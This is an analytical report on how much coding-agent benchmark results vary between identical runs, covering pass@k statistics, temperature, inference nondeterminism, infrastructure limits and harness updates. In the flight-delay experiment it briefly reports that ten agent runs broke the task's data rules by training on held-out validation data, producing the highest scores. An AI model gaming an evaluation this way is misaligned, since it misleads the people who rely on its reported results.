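IDE-Bench's pass@1 scores very probably come from a single attempt at each task. All the published scores are multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which is one task in 80, while an average over 400 attempts could move in steps of 0.25. AfterQuery's *IDE Arena*, the instructions for an earlier version of the harness, also gives a single attempt as the default. Other benchmarks use pass@1 to mean an average. Epoch AI, for example, reports pass@1 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE from four attempts at every task.

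Mateega and colleagues recommend Sonnet for first-attempt success because it solved 70 tasks on the first try, compared with 68 for GPT 5.2. Over all five attempts, GPT 5.2 is slightly ahead, with about 337 passes to Sonnet's 333. Sonnet's first-attempt success rate was more than four percentage points above its average, a fairly large gap to arise by chance. The first-attempt and average figures may come from slightly different sets of runs, since the tool-use analysis kept only the latest version of any attempt that was rerun.

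The choice of baseline affects the paper's most practical claim, that models with a pass@5 of 85% or more are ready for production. IDE-Bench argues that these models must succeed consistently on the first attempt because they gain only 1.25 to 11.25 points from retries. DeepSeek V3.2 gains 40 points and Grok 4.1 Fast gains 32.5, which the paper interprets as a sign of inconsistent behaviour.

The data don't show a break at 85%. Codex Max is at exactly 85% and gains 11.25 points, the same as Qwen3 Max, which is almost nine points lower. Llama 4 Scout, at the bottom of the table, gains only 3.75 points because it fails nearly every task even after repeated attempts. Sonnet's gain, the paper's best example of stability, is 1.25 points when measured from its first attempt but 5.5 points when measured from the average of all five.

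A gain in percentage points also depends on how much room there is above pass@1. GPT 5.2 failed 12 tasks on the first attempt and solved eight of them on a later one, or two-thirds, the highest share of any of the 15 models. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 32 of its 55 initial failures, or 58%. By this measure, GPT 5.2, the top model on the "production-ready" side, benefits from retries at least as much as DeepSeek V3.2, which the paper calls unstable. Opus solved two of its 13 initial failures and Sonnet one of ten.

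Pass@5 is also the wrong score for such a threshold, because a model with only a 35% chance of solving each task would meet it.

### Near misses

Sonnet, Opus and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of the 12 tests (91.7%) on every attempt at one task and still scored zero. The task was to repair a script that analyses how often users reach a service's request limit. GPT 5.2 and Codex Max passed all 12 tests on every attempt. Opus had a similar result on a task in a document translation service, where it repeatedly passed 92.3% of the tests but never all of them.

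Mateega and colleagues think the usual cause is a small mismatch in the required output, such as its format or order, and suggest that correcting such code by hand may be quicker than regenerating it. That seems right for these cases, since a failure that recurs identically in five attempts would probably recur in a sixth. But the developer would have to know what is wrong, and the agent's users don't have the hidden tests.

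Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Sonnet passed 90% of the tests on another task, one of three that none of the 15 models ever solved. Mateega and colleagues checked that a reference solution passes every test, but the tests may still require something the task description leaves out. The paper mentions "requirements hidden in the tests" as one cause of near misses.

Near misses also help explain why steady models differ sharply on individual tasks. On one Java task, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and Opus succeeded on all five attempts, while Codex Max failed all five. On one C++ task, Sonnet always succeeded and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 always failed. When a model fails every attempt like this, switching to another model helps but retrying doesn't.

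### How the attempts failed

To find out what went wrong, Mateega and colleagues searched the logs for twelve patterns, each with a fixed rule. Three were common among the roughly 3,170 failed attempts:

| Pattern | Rule | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Premature editing | the agent read fewer than three different files before its first edit | 63.0% |
| Thrashing | it edited the same file more than four times | 28.2% |
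| Context loss | it read the same file more than five times | 27.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one attempt can show several patterns. Thrashing and context loss occurred together in 599 failed attempts. The remaining nine patterns include repeated syntax errors, edits to the wrong files, long searches without edits, and test environment failures unrelated to the model.

Four weak models (both Llama 4 models, Grok Code Fast 1 and DeepSeek R1) account for more than 60% of the premature editing cases, while the five strongest models had between 8 and 30 cases each. When the strong models failed, they had usually read enough files but then kept revising without reaching a working version. Context loss appears in 74.6% of Sonnet's failed attempts. The harness may contribute to this because it can drop older messages once a conversation passes 25 messages. If a dropped message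 contained a file, the agent has to read that file again.

These patterns are limited evidence about run-to-run variation because the paper counts them only among failures, and five reads of one file may be just as common in long attempts that succeed. The paper doesn't compare successful and failed attempts by one model at one task, which would show what separates a good run from a bad one. It does compare models with each other. Models that averaged at least eight tool calls before the first edit succeeded on 60.2% of attempts, while those that averaged fewer than four succeeded on 6.9%. But DeepSeek V3.2, the most variable model, averaged more than nine calls before its first edit, so exploring first doesn't by itself make an agent predictable.

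### The advice on choosing and pairing models

Mateega and colleagues recommend Opus or Sonnet where predictable behaviour matters and GPT 5.2 for solving as many tasks as possible, which the models' within-task variances support. They also suggest Gemini 3 Pro for research, arguing that its higher variance helps to explore different solutions. This advice is weaker because variation in test results doesn't show that the solutions differ in any interesting way. GPT 5.2 also solved more tasks within five attempts, 76 compared with 64 for Gemini 3 Pro.

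Opus was predictable but used more tokens, averaging 1.35 million per successful attempt, about twice as many as GPT 5.2 and almost five times as many as Codex Max.

The paper proposes three pairs of models, with the second taking over when the first fails:

- **Grok 4.1 Fast, then Claude Haiku 4.5.** Together they solved 71 tasks. Haiku alone solved 70, so the point of the pair is to save tokens on the 67.5% of tasks that Grok can handle. But 67.5% is Grok's score with five attempts, and it solved only 35% at the first. Five failed attempts by Grok use about a million tokens, more than the 706,000 of an average attempt by Haiku.
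- **GPT 5.2, then Sonnet.** This pair solved 77 tasks, which is every task that any model solved, but GPT 5.2 alone solved 76.
- **Opus, then GPT 5.2 when Opus reaches its turn limit.** The median attempt by Opus used all 100 turns. Under this rule about half of all tasks would go to GPT 5.2, including many that Opus had already solved. (Another passage in the paper puts the share of Opus attempts that run past the limit at only about 15%.)

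All these totals count a task as solved if either model succeeds in any of five attempts, so a pair can need ten attempts at one task. The first two pairs also need a verifier to decide when the second model should take over, but a developer who asks for a new feature often doesn't have a verifier yet.

Mateega and colleagues' case for predictability depends on the claim that "inconsistent assistance reduces trust even when average performance is competitive". They didn't test this. All 6,000 attempts ran automatically, no developer used or rated any of the agents, and the paper cites no user study to support the claim.

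## How much do results change between identical runs in other coding tests?

Mateega and colleagues did not publish success counts for individual IDE-Bench tasks, so it is hard to tell how often a model's results changed between runs. Other researchers have repeated coding tests more often or published more detail. In their tests, total scores usually changed by only a few percentage points between runs, but results on many individual tasks changed much more.

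### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues collected the largest of these data sets, with 60,000 attempts. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times. The models were Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, the same model after further training on coding tasks; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The researchers wrote one of the harnesses, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it to train their model.

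The table gives the average score over ten benchmark runs and the standard deviation of those ten scores, in percentage points. The first two columns of numbers are for runs at the temperature each model's developers recommend.

| Model | Harness | Average score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
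| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

In ten identical runs in R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gain of two or three points based on one run of each version may therefore be due to chance.

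Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the standard deviation. The harness seems to matter more, since scores varied more in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent in all six possible comparisons. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce all six in the same direction. The harness had an even larger effect on Devstral-2's average score, which was nearly twice as high in nano-agent.

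DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Dividing pass^5 by pass@1 gives the chance that a task solved on the first attempt is also solved on the next four, which is 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2.

For DeepSWE-preview, pass@5 is 37.4 points higher than pass^5. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between optimistic and pessimistic scores, but that figure is the difference between pass@1 and pass@5.

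### Why a steady total can hide unsteady tasks

The standard deviation of 1.5 points is much smaller than the gap of 37 points, but both describe the same attempts and are related by a short calculation.

In one benchmark run, each task contributes a 1 or a 0, and the score is the sum divided by N, the number of tasks. If the attempts at different tasks are independent, the variance of the sum is the sum of the separate variances, p(1 − p) for each task. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². The sum of the N task variances is N times the within-task variance, so

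variance of the score = within-task variance / N

standard deviation of the score = √(within-task variance / N).

In the six-task grid from the start of this subject, the within-task variance is 0.083. The formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.083/6), or about 12 points, compared with an actual 14 points for the five column scores. With 500 tasks, the same within-task variance would give a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, because lucky and unlucky results cancel out more completely when there are more tasks.

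The extreme case is an agent with a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. No one could predict whether it would solve a given task, but its total score would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 percentage points and would nearly always fall between 45% and 55%.

The formula can also estimate within-task variance from the spread between runs. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points in R2E-Gym implies a within-task variance of about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. Its total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so about half of the variance is within tasks and the ICC is near 0.5. This is a new, rough calculation, not a figure from the paper. It implies that two runs disagree on about 110 of the 500 tasks, with about 55 changing from pass to fail and a similar number from fail to pass. Because these changes mostly cancel out, the total typically changes by only about ten tasks.

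The ICC estimate is uncertain mainly because the standard deviation comes from ten runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 1.0, which would give an ICC of about 0.76, or as high as the maximum of 2.1, which would give an ICC of 0. Anything that affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server, would also make the estimated within-task variance too high.

Two checks suggest the estimate is about right. Fitting a beta-binomial model to DeepSWE-preview's average, pass@5 and pass^5 gives an ICC of about 0.6. Averaging the variances over all twelve configurations, which removes much of the noise, gives 0.51. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the standard deviation of 1.1 points implies an ICC of 0.74, and the beta-binomial fit gives a little over 0.7.

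### LeetCode problems are mostly all or nothing

Zhou and colleagues published the variance components directly, so readers don't have to infer them from totals. On 22 March 2026, they took the newest public LeetCode problems and asked 16 models to solve each one in Python. In each run, a model gave one answer per problem, which it could not test or revise, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected it. The temperature was 0.3 wherever the provider allowed it. The researchers ran the test five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a shorter one, and 99 problems had complete results.

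The table shows six of the models with the detailed prompt. Its last column is twice the within-task variance.

| Model | Pass rate | Passed on all five runs | Within-task variance | Between-task variance | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 32.3% | 0.011 | 0.218 | 0.95 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 43.4% | 0.042 | 0.209 | 0.83 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 0.054 | 0.188 | 0.78 | 11% |
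| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 36.4% | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.65 | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 67.7% | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 75.8% | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.66 | 8% |

Qwen-Turbo has the highest ICC of the 16 models, and its results change the least between runs, but most of that consistency is repeated failure. It solved about a third of the problems on all five runs and passed only about 4% of its attempts at the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro has one of the lower ICCs, yet it solved more than twice as many problems on all five runs.

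Results change between identical runs about equally often for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lower ICC (0.66 versus 0.83) because it solves most of the problems nearly every time, which leaves little variance between problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost the same ICC as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but any two of its attempts at the same problem are about twice as likely to disagree.

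Gemini 2.5 Flash passed slightly more attempts than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet had about half the within-task variance and seven more problems that it solved on all five runs.

The ICCs with this prompt are high, from 0.59 to 0.95, because few problems gave mixed results. The share that a model passed on all five runs or on none averaged about 80% and ranged from 65% to 95%. (Zhou and colleagues also use the ICC to work out how little precision extra repetition buys, which bears on how many attempts a comparison needs.)

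The total scores are not especially steady, however. GPT-4.1's within-task variance is about half the rough estimate for DeepSWE-preview. But its benchmark has only 99 problems, so its score on one run would still have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 for DeepSWE-preview on 500 tasks.

### One task, 52 runs for each pairing

Both of those studies record only passes and fails. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a single task and a continuous score to measure how much the quality of an agent's finished work varies between runs.

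The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the carrier, the route and the time of departure. It may change the code and run up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. It can use 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and another 100,000 from 2006 to check its progress. The researchers then score the final program on a million flights from 2006 that the agent never saw.

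The score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

The main experiment tested three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models each, with 52 runs for each of the six pairings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the flights meant for checking. The table excludes these ten runs, which included the seven highest scores in the experiment.

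| Harness and model | Runs | Average AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |

The best and worst of the six averages are 0.0095 apart. The median standard deviation within a pairing is 0.0107, so runs of the same pairing typically vary more than the six averages do. In a new calculation from the table, differences between pairings account for less than a tenth of the total variance in scores. The rest is variation between runs with identical settings.

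Comparisons of harnesses based on only a few runs are unreliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took pairs of harnesses with the same model and compared the average of three runs of each, for every possible choice of runs. Depending on the pair, the harness with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, where a coin toss would give 50%.

The variation probably comes from differences in the quality of the agents' programs, not from the scoring. With a million test flights, chance in the scoring contributes about 0.0005. Training the same finished program again changed its AUC by only about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked.

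The design can also detect a real improvement. When the same three harnesses used GLM-5.3, a larger model than GLM-5.3 Flash, the average rose by 0.0091, far more than chance would explain with about 150 runs per model. But the improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of a single pairing, so someone who tried each model once would see GLM-5.3 Flash score higher 28% of the time.

All the programs did worse on flights from 2007, where they kept only a third of their gain over the original. The averages of the six pairings moved closer together, to within 0.0021, and the median standard deviation fell to 0.0060. The differences between pairings became even smaller relative to the differences between runs.

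These numbers come from a single task, and another task could easily give a different ratio. The type of ICC used for the other studies can't be calculated here because it requires between-task variance.

### Do newer models give steadier results?

The first two studies used models far weaker than the strongest available at the end of 2026. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested newer ones on finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each of the 17 tasks asks for a Python function, and an attempt passes only if the function matches a reference solution on every test input. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, each time writing a single answer without running any code. Six of them also worked as agents that could run and revise their code, in a simple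 harness called SimpleAgent and in OpenHands, a widely used open-source harness.

| Model | How it worked | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | single answer | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | single answer | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | single answer | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | single answer | 80.0% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | single answer | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
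| Claude Opus 5 | SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | single answer | 62.4% | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenHands | 52.9% | 72.9% | 30.6% |

Among the six models that worked as agents, Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands had the highest pass^3, at 78.8%. It solved 13 of the 17 tasks on all five attempts, compared with 10 when it gave a single answer. It lost the other 21 points on four tasks, one that it never solved and three that it solved on only some attempts. Claude Fable 5.1, giving single answers, did slightly better than Opus 5 did as an agent. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the code while Claude Fable 5.1 tested it and decided when to submit, and the pair reached a pass^3 of 88.8%.

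GPT-6 Astra beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on pass@3 but trails it on pass^3. The same reversal appeared on Thinkingbox, though the evidence here is weak because three points of pass^3 equal half a task.

Kimi K3 looks erratic, as it did on Thinkingbox. With single answers, it had mixed results on 9 of the 17 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had them on 5. Hosting may explain part of the difference, because about half of Kimi K3's attempts ran at one provider and half at another. Kimi K3 did worse in OpenHands than with single answers. On one task it went from five passes to none because every attempt ran out of tokens before submitting anything. Across all six models, 83 of the 510 attempts in OpenHands ended at a token or time limit. Hamdi and colleagues count these as failures, so higher limits might have produced higher consistency scores.

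Simulated users and longer projects add more sources of variation. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test used by Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. The test has 16 scenarios based on real programming work. A language model plays the user in each scenario twice, once as relaxed and once as rude, giving 32 conversations. Each conversation passes or fails based on automatic checks, such as running the project's tests, and another language model grades the agent's behaviour. The main score, a "quality index" from 0 to 100, averages the pass rate with five of these grades.

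To see how steady the index is, the researchers ran GLM-5.1 five times. They chose it as a middling model whose results were likely to vary. The index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, but half of the 32 conversations had mixed results:

| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

These counts give a pass@1 of 72.5%, a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 47%. A new calculation from them gives a within-task variance of 0.128 and an ICC of about 0.37, so two attempts at the same conversation disagree about a quarter of the time. By the square-root formula, the pass rate should have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The pass rate makes up a sixth of the index, so a 6-point change in the pass rate moves the index by one point.

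Thirty-two conversations may be enough to measure the index, as Podivilov and colleagues infer from its small variation, but they aren't enough to measure the pass rate. In the Claude Code harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 90.6% of the checks and the larger Opus 4.7 passed 81.2%, a difference of three conversations. If those models vary nearly as much as GLM-5.1, that difference could easily be due to chance.

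In *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), an agent builds a web application and then extends it nine times in response to new requests. The test covers 32 applications and 320 requests in total. After each request, a second agent opens the application in a browser and tests both new and old functions. The main score, Grade, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the test results with a range of assumptions about how poor a result a user would accept before giving up.

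Averaged over three runs, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and Kimi K3 0.684. Nukrai and colleagues don't rank one above the other because the 0.010 gap is within the variation between runs. The worst of the 14 models scored 0.162, more than 0.5 below the best, and that difference is far too large to be chance.

Each EvoWeb run repeats a sequence of ten requests for each application, and only the first request starts from the same files every time. From the second request on, the agent builds on the code it has already written, which differs between runs. A mistake on an early request can cause several later ones to fail, and models did worse on requests that relied on more of the earlier functions.

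### Why the figures from different tests do not compare directly

Two attempts at the same task give different results 2% of the time for Qwen-Turbo on LeetCode and 26% of the time for GLM-5.1 in AgentLens. These rates are not a fair comparison of the two models, because the models attempted different tasks and the tests differ in nearly every other way too.

The mix of tasks probably matters most. For any given model, most of the LeetCode problems were very easy or very hard, which left little room for results to change. Explyt picked a model for which many of its scenarios would be borderline. Results in AgentLens might be much steadier with a stronger model, or with a much weaker one that nearly always failed.

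The sampling settings also differ. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and warn that their results may not apply at the higher temperatures common in pass@k studies. Bjarnason and colleagues used temperatures from 0 to 1.0, but their totals were no steadier at 0, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. Their agents also worked through many steps per attempt, which gives small differences more chances to grow than a single answer does.

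How much results vary between runs can depend on how they are scored. In the flight-delay experiment, all 302 runs that followed the rules produced a better program than the original. If the researchers had recorded only whether the agent improved the program, all 302 would have passed and the variance would have been zero. If they had instead required the same programs to reach an AUC of 0.74, OpenCode with GLM-5.3 Flash would have passed about half the time, and the variance of a pass/fail score is highest when half the runs pass.

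A model's ICC can vary even on the same set of tasks. When Zhou and colleagues switched from the detailed prompt to the shorter one, keeping the problems, judge and models the same, the ICC of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.83 to 0.92 and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 0.65 to 0.47. For each model, the intervals for the two prompts overlap, so some of the change may be chance.

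## Why do identical runs differ, and what makes them more alike?

Pass/fail results show that two attempts ended differently, but not why. Some of the variation comes from the model, which picks its words partly at random. Other causes are the computers that run it, the tools and tests around it, and updates that change the agent from one week to the next. Lowering the temperature, the usual first remedy, has not made results steadier on coding tasks.

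### What the temperature setting does

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature and turns them into probabilities, so each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose the two best candidates have scores one point apart and the rest are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the better one 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, at 0.2 more than 99% of the time, and at 0 it always does.

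On short tasks, lowering the temperature mostly makes runs more alike. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models questions to answer by searching ten paragraphs of text, usually in four or five steps. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions on every run at temperature 0. At 0.7, they averaged about two different sequences of actions per question. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, still averaged 2.3 sequences at temperature 0. The share of correct answers changed by at most two percentage points for any of the four models.

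The setting doesn't always have the expected effect. On the service Mehta used, Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in more than 99% of runs even at 0.7, until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. An experimenter who missed this would have thought the model was exceptionally consistent.

### Rounding errors that depend on other users

Even at temperature 0, runs often differ because computers round numbers. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits stores 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

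Models score each token by adding up very long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can slightly change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying order to the way servers batch requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and its programs split up the sums differently for small and large batches. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although a server that receives exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same answers. Many engineers had instead blamed graphics chips, whose many cores finish their parts of a sum at unpredictable moments.

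The differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token ranks first when two have nearly the same score. The lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, according to UNC Charlotte course slides. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. After the lab rewrote the programs to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

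LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same method in SGLang, a program for running models. Repeated requests produced up to 18 different texts in normal operation and only one in the new mode. The method slows the model somewhat, and only someone who controls the server can switch it on. Hardware can matter too. Bjarnason and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, who traced differences at temperature 0 to rounding and the hardware configuration.

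### How a small difference grows

One different token can change the rest of an attempt because the model generates each token based on the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where two attempts at the same SWE-bench task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the median position was the 5th token at the recommended temperature of 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. The first difference always came within the first 1% of an attempt.

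In one of their examples, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run proposed searching for the relevant class, and the other proposed checking the source code. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole folder. The first had the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second examined the code's structure more carefully and solved the task.

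One pair of runs can't establish that the 94th token caused the failure. Either run might have ended differently if it had been repeated from that point. Mehta's data suggest that many early differences don't matter. Agreement between an agent's runs at the second step was little better than a coin toss at predicting whether the final answer would be right.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more from run to run, since small differences have more time to grow. A simple calculation supports this only up to a point. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time, so the variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.24. On a 200-step task it succeeds 13% of the time, and the variance falls to 0.12 because the agent now fails fairly consistently.

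Length doesn't explain the differences between models either. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 about 11, yet Claude's step count typically varied by 18% of its average from run to run, and GPT-5's by 30%.

### Why a lower temperature does not buy reliability

Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference between DeepSWE-preview's runs by about fifty tokens, but it also lowered the model's scores. In nano-agent, the model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while the standard deviation of its total score stayed at 1.0 points. In R2E-Gym, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, again with no change in the standard deviation.

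A new, rough calculation suggests that setting the temperature to 0 made runs in nano-agent less reliable, with the chance of solving a task twice in a row (pass^2) falling from roughly 26% to 15%. By the square-root formula, a standard deviation of 1.0 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.05, and pass^2 equals pass@1 minus the within-task variance.

Other models lost little or nothing at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at 0. DeepSWE-preview may be more sensitive to temperature because its developers probably trained it with random sampling. Always choosing the most probable token could therefore produce text unlike the text it was trained on.

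Removing the rounding differences as well doesn't make an agent reliably repeat its successes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, at temperature 0 and with arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch. Compared with ordinary sampling, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. In all three cases it stayed well below pass@1, which was 26% to 29%. The remaining variation presumably came from the environment, such as a window opening a moment later and changing the screenshot. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

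### Memory, time limits and unstable tests

A coding agent depends on the machine where it installs packages and runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The experiment varied only the available computing resources, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. In the strictest of six setups, the system stopped any attempt that exceeded the task's recommended resources, even briefly. The infrastructure error rate was 5.8% in that setup, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than in the strictest setup.

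Most of that gain came from letting agents use methods that need a lot of memory, rather than from preventing accidental crashes. Up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages and exceed a tight memory limit before writing any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

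A fixed limit mostly changes which tasks an agent can solve. It makes identical runs differ when memory use is close to the limit, or when the agent picks a memory-heavy method on one run and a lighter one on the next. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but has not measured the effect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its limits by the same method, and Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

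A test can also give different results on the same code if it depends on the date, the network or the speed of the machine. To measure this variation, a researcher can save an agent's finished code and test it repeatedly. Any change in the result must then come from the tests or the machine. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made a similar check in their flight-delay experiment and found almost no variation.

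Tasks may also break as the outside software they rely on changes. In May 2026, the benchmark's makers revised 28 tasks because of such changes, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. Every task then had at least one success, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* compares 14 combinations of model and harness on the old and new versions. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, scoring 12.1 points higher on the new version even though the agent had not improved.

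### Updates that change the agent

A provider can replace a hosted model without announcing it, and developers often suspect this when their results get worse. A change in the harness could also be the cause. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source harnesses had between 1.5 and 18 new releases a week. Most such tools update automatically or prompt users to update, so a two-week experiment may test several different agents under one name.

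To isolate the effect of the harness, the researchers tested 35 successive versions of Qwen Code with the same model, which they ran on their own server so that nobody could change it. Each version attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across versions, with no significant trend, although the latest versions used about 70% more tokens per task than the earliest.

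Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in score between versions to the harness. They rule out chance because the first and second runs did not differ significantly, but that test only checks whether one set of runs was better overall. Two attempts at the same task disagreed 12.3% of the time, which gives a within-task variance of 0.0615. The standard deviation of an average over two runs of 50 tasks is then √(0.0615/100), or 2.5 points. Chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good versions over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some versions probably do differ, but a drop of three or four points from one version to the next is weak evidence that the newer one is worse.

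### Training on successful attempts

Fixing the harness version and the machine's resources removes some causes of variation, but it doesn't make the agent better at a task it solves half the time. Reinforcement learning can do that by having the model attempt each training task several times and making the successful attempts more likely. This only works on training tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always, because it needs successes to learn from and room to improve.

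Milletarì and Kundu found that such training, on business workflows rather than code, left Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 almost unchanged but raised its pass@1 in all five business areas, by between 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. On a task the model solves half the time, raising its success rate to 70% would leave pass@20 at practically 100% but lift pass^5 from 3% to 17%.

Pass rates fell on many tasks after training, which the averages don't show. Of the 507 tasks, 291 improved, 126 got worse and 90 stayed the same. Many of the small changes are probably luck, but on 164 tasks the change was larger than its 95% margin of error. Chance alone would produce only about 25 changes that large.

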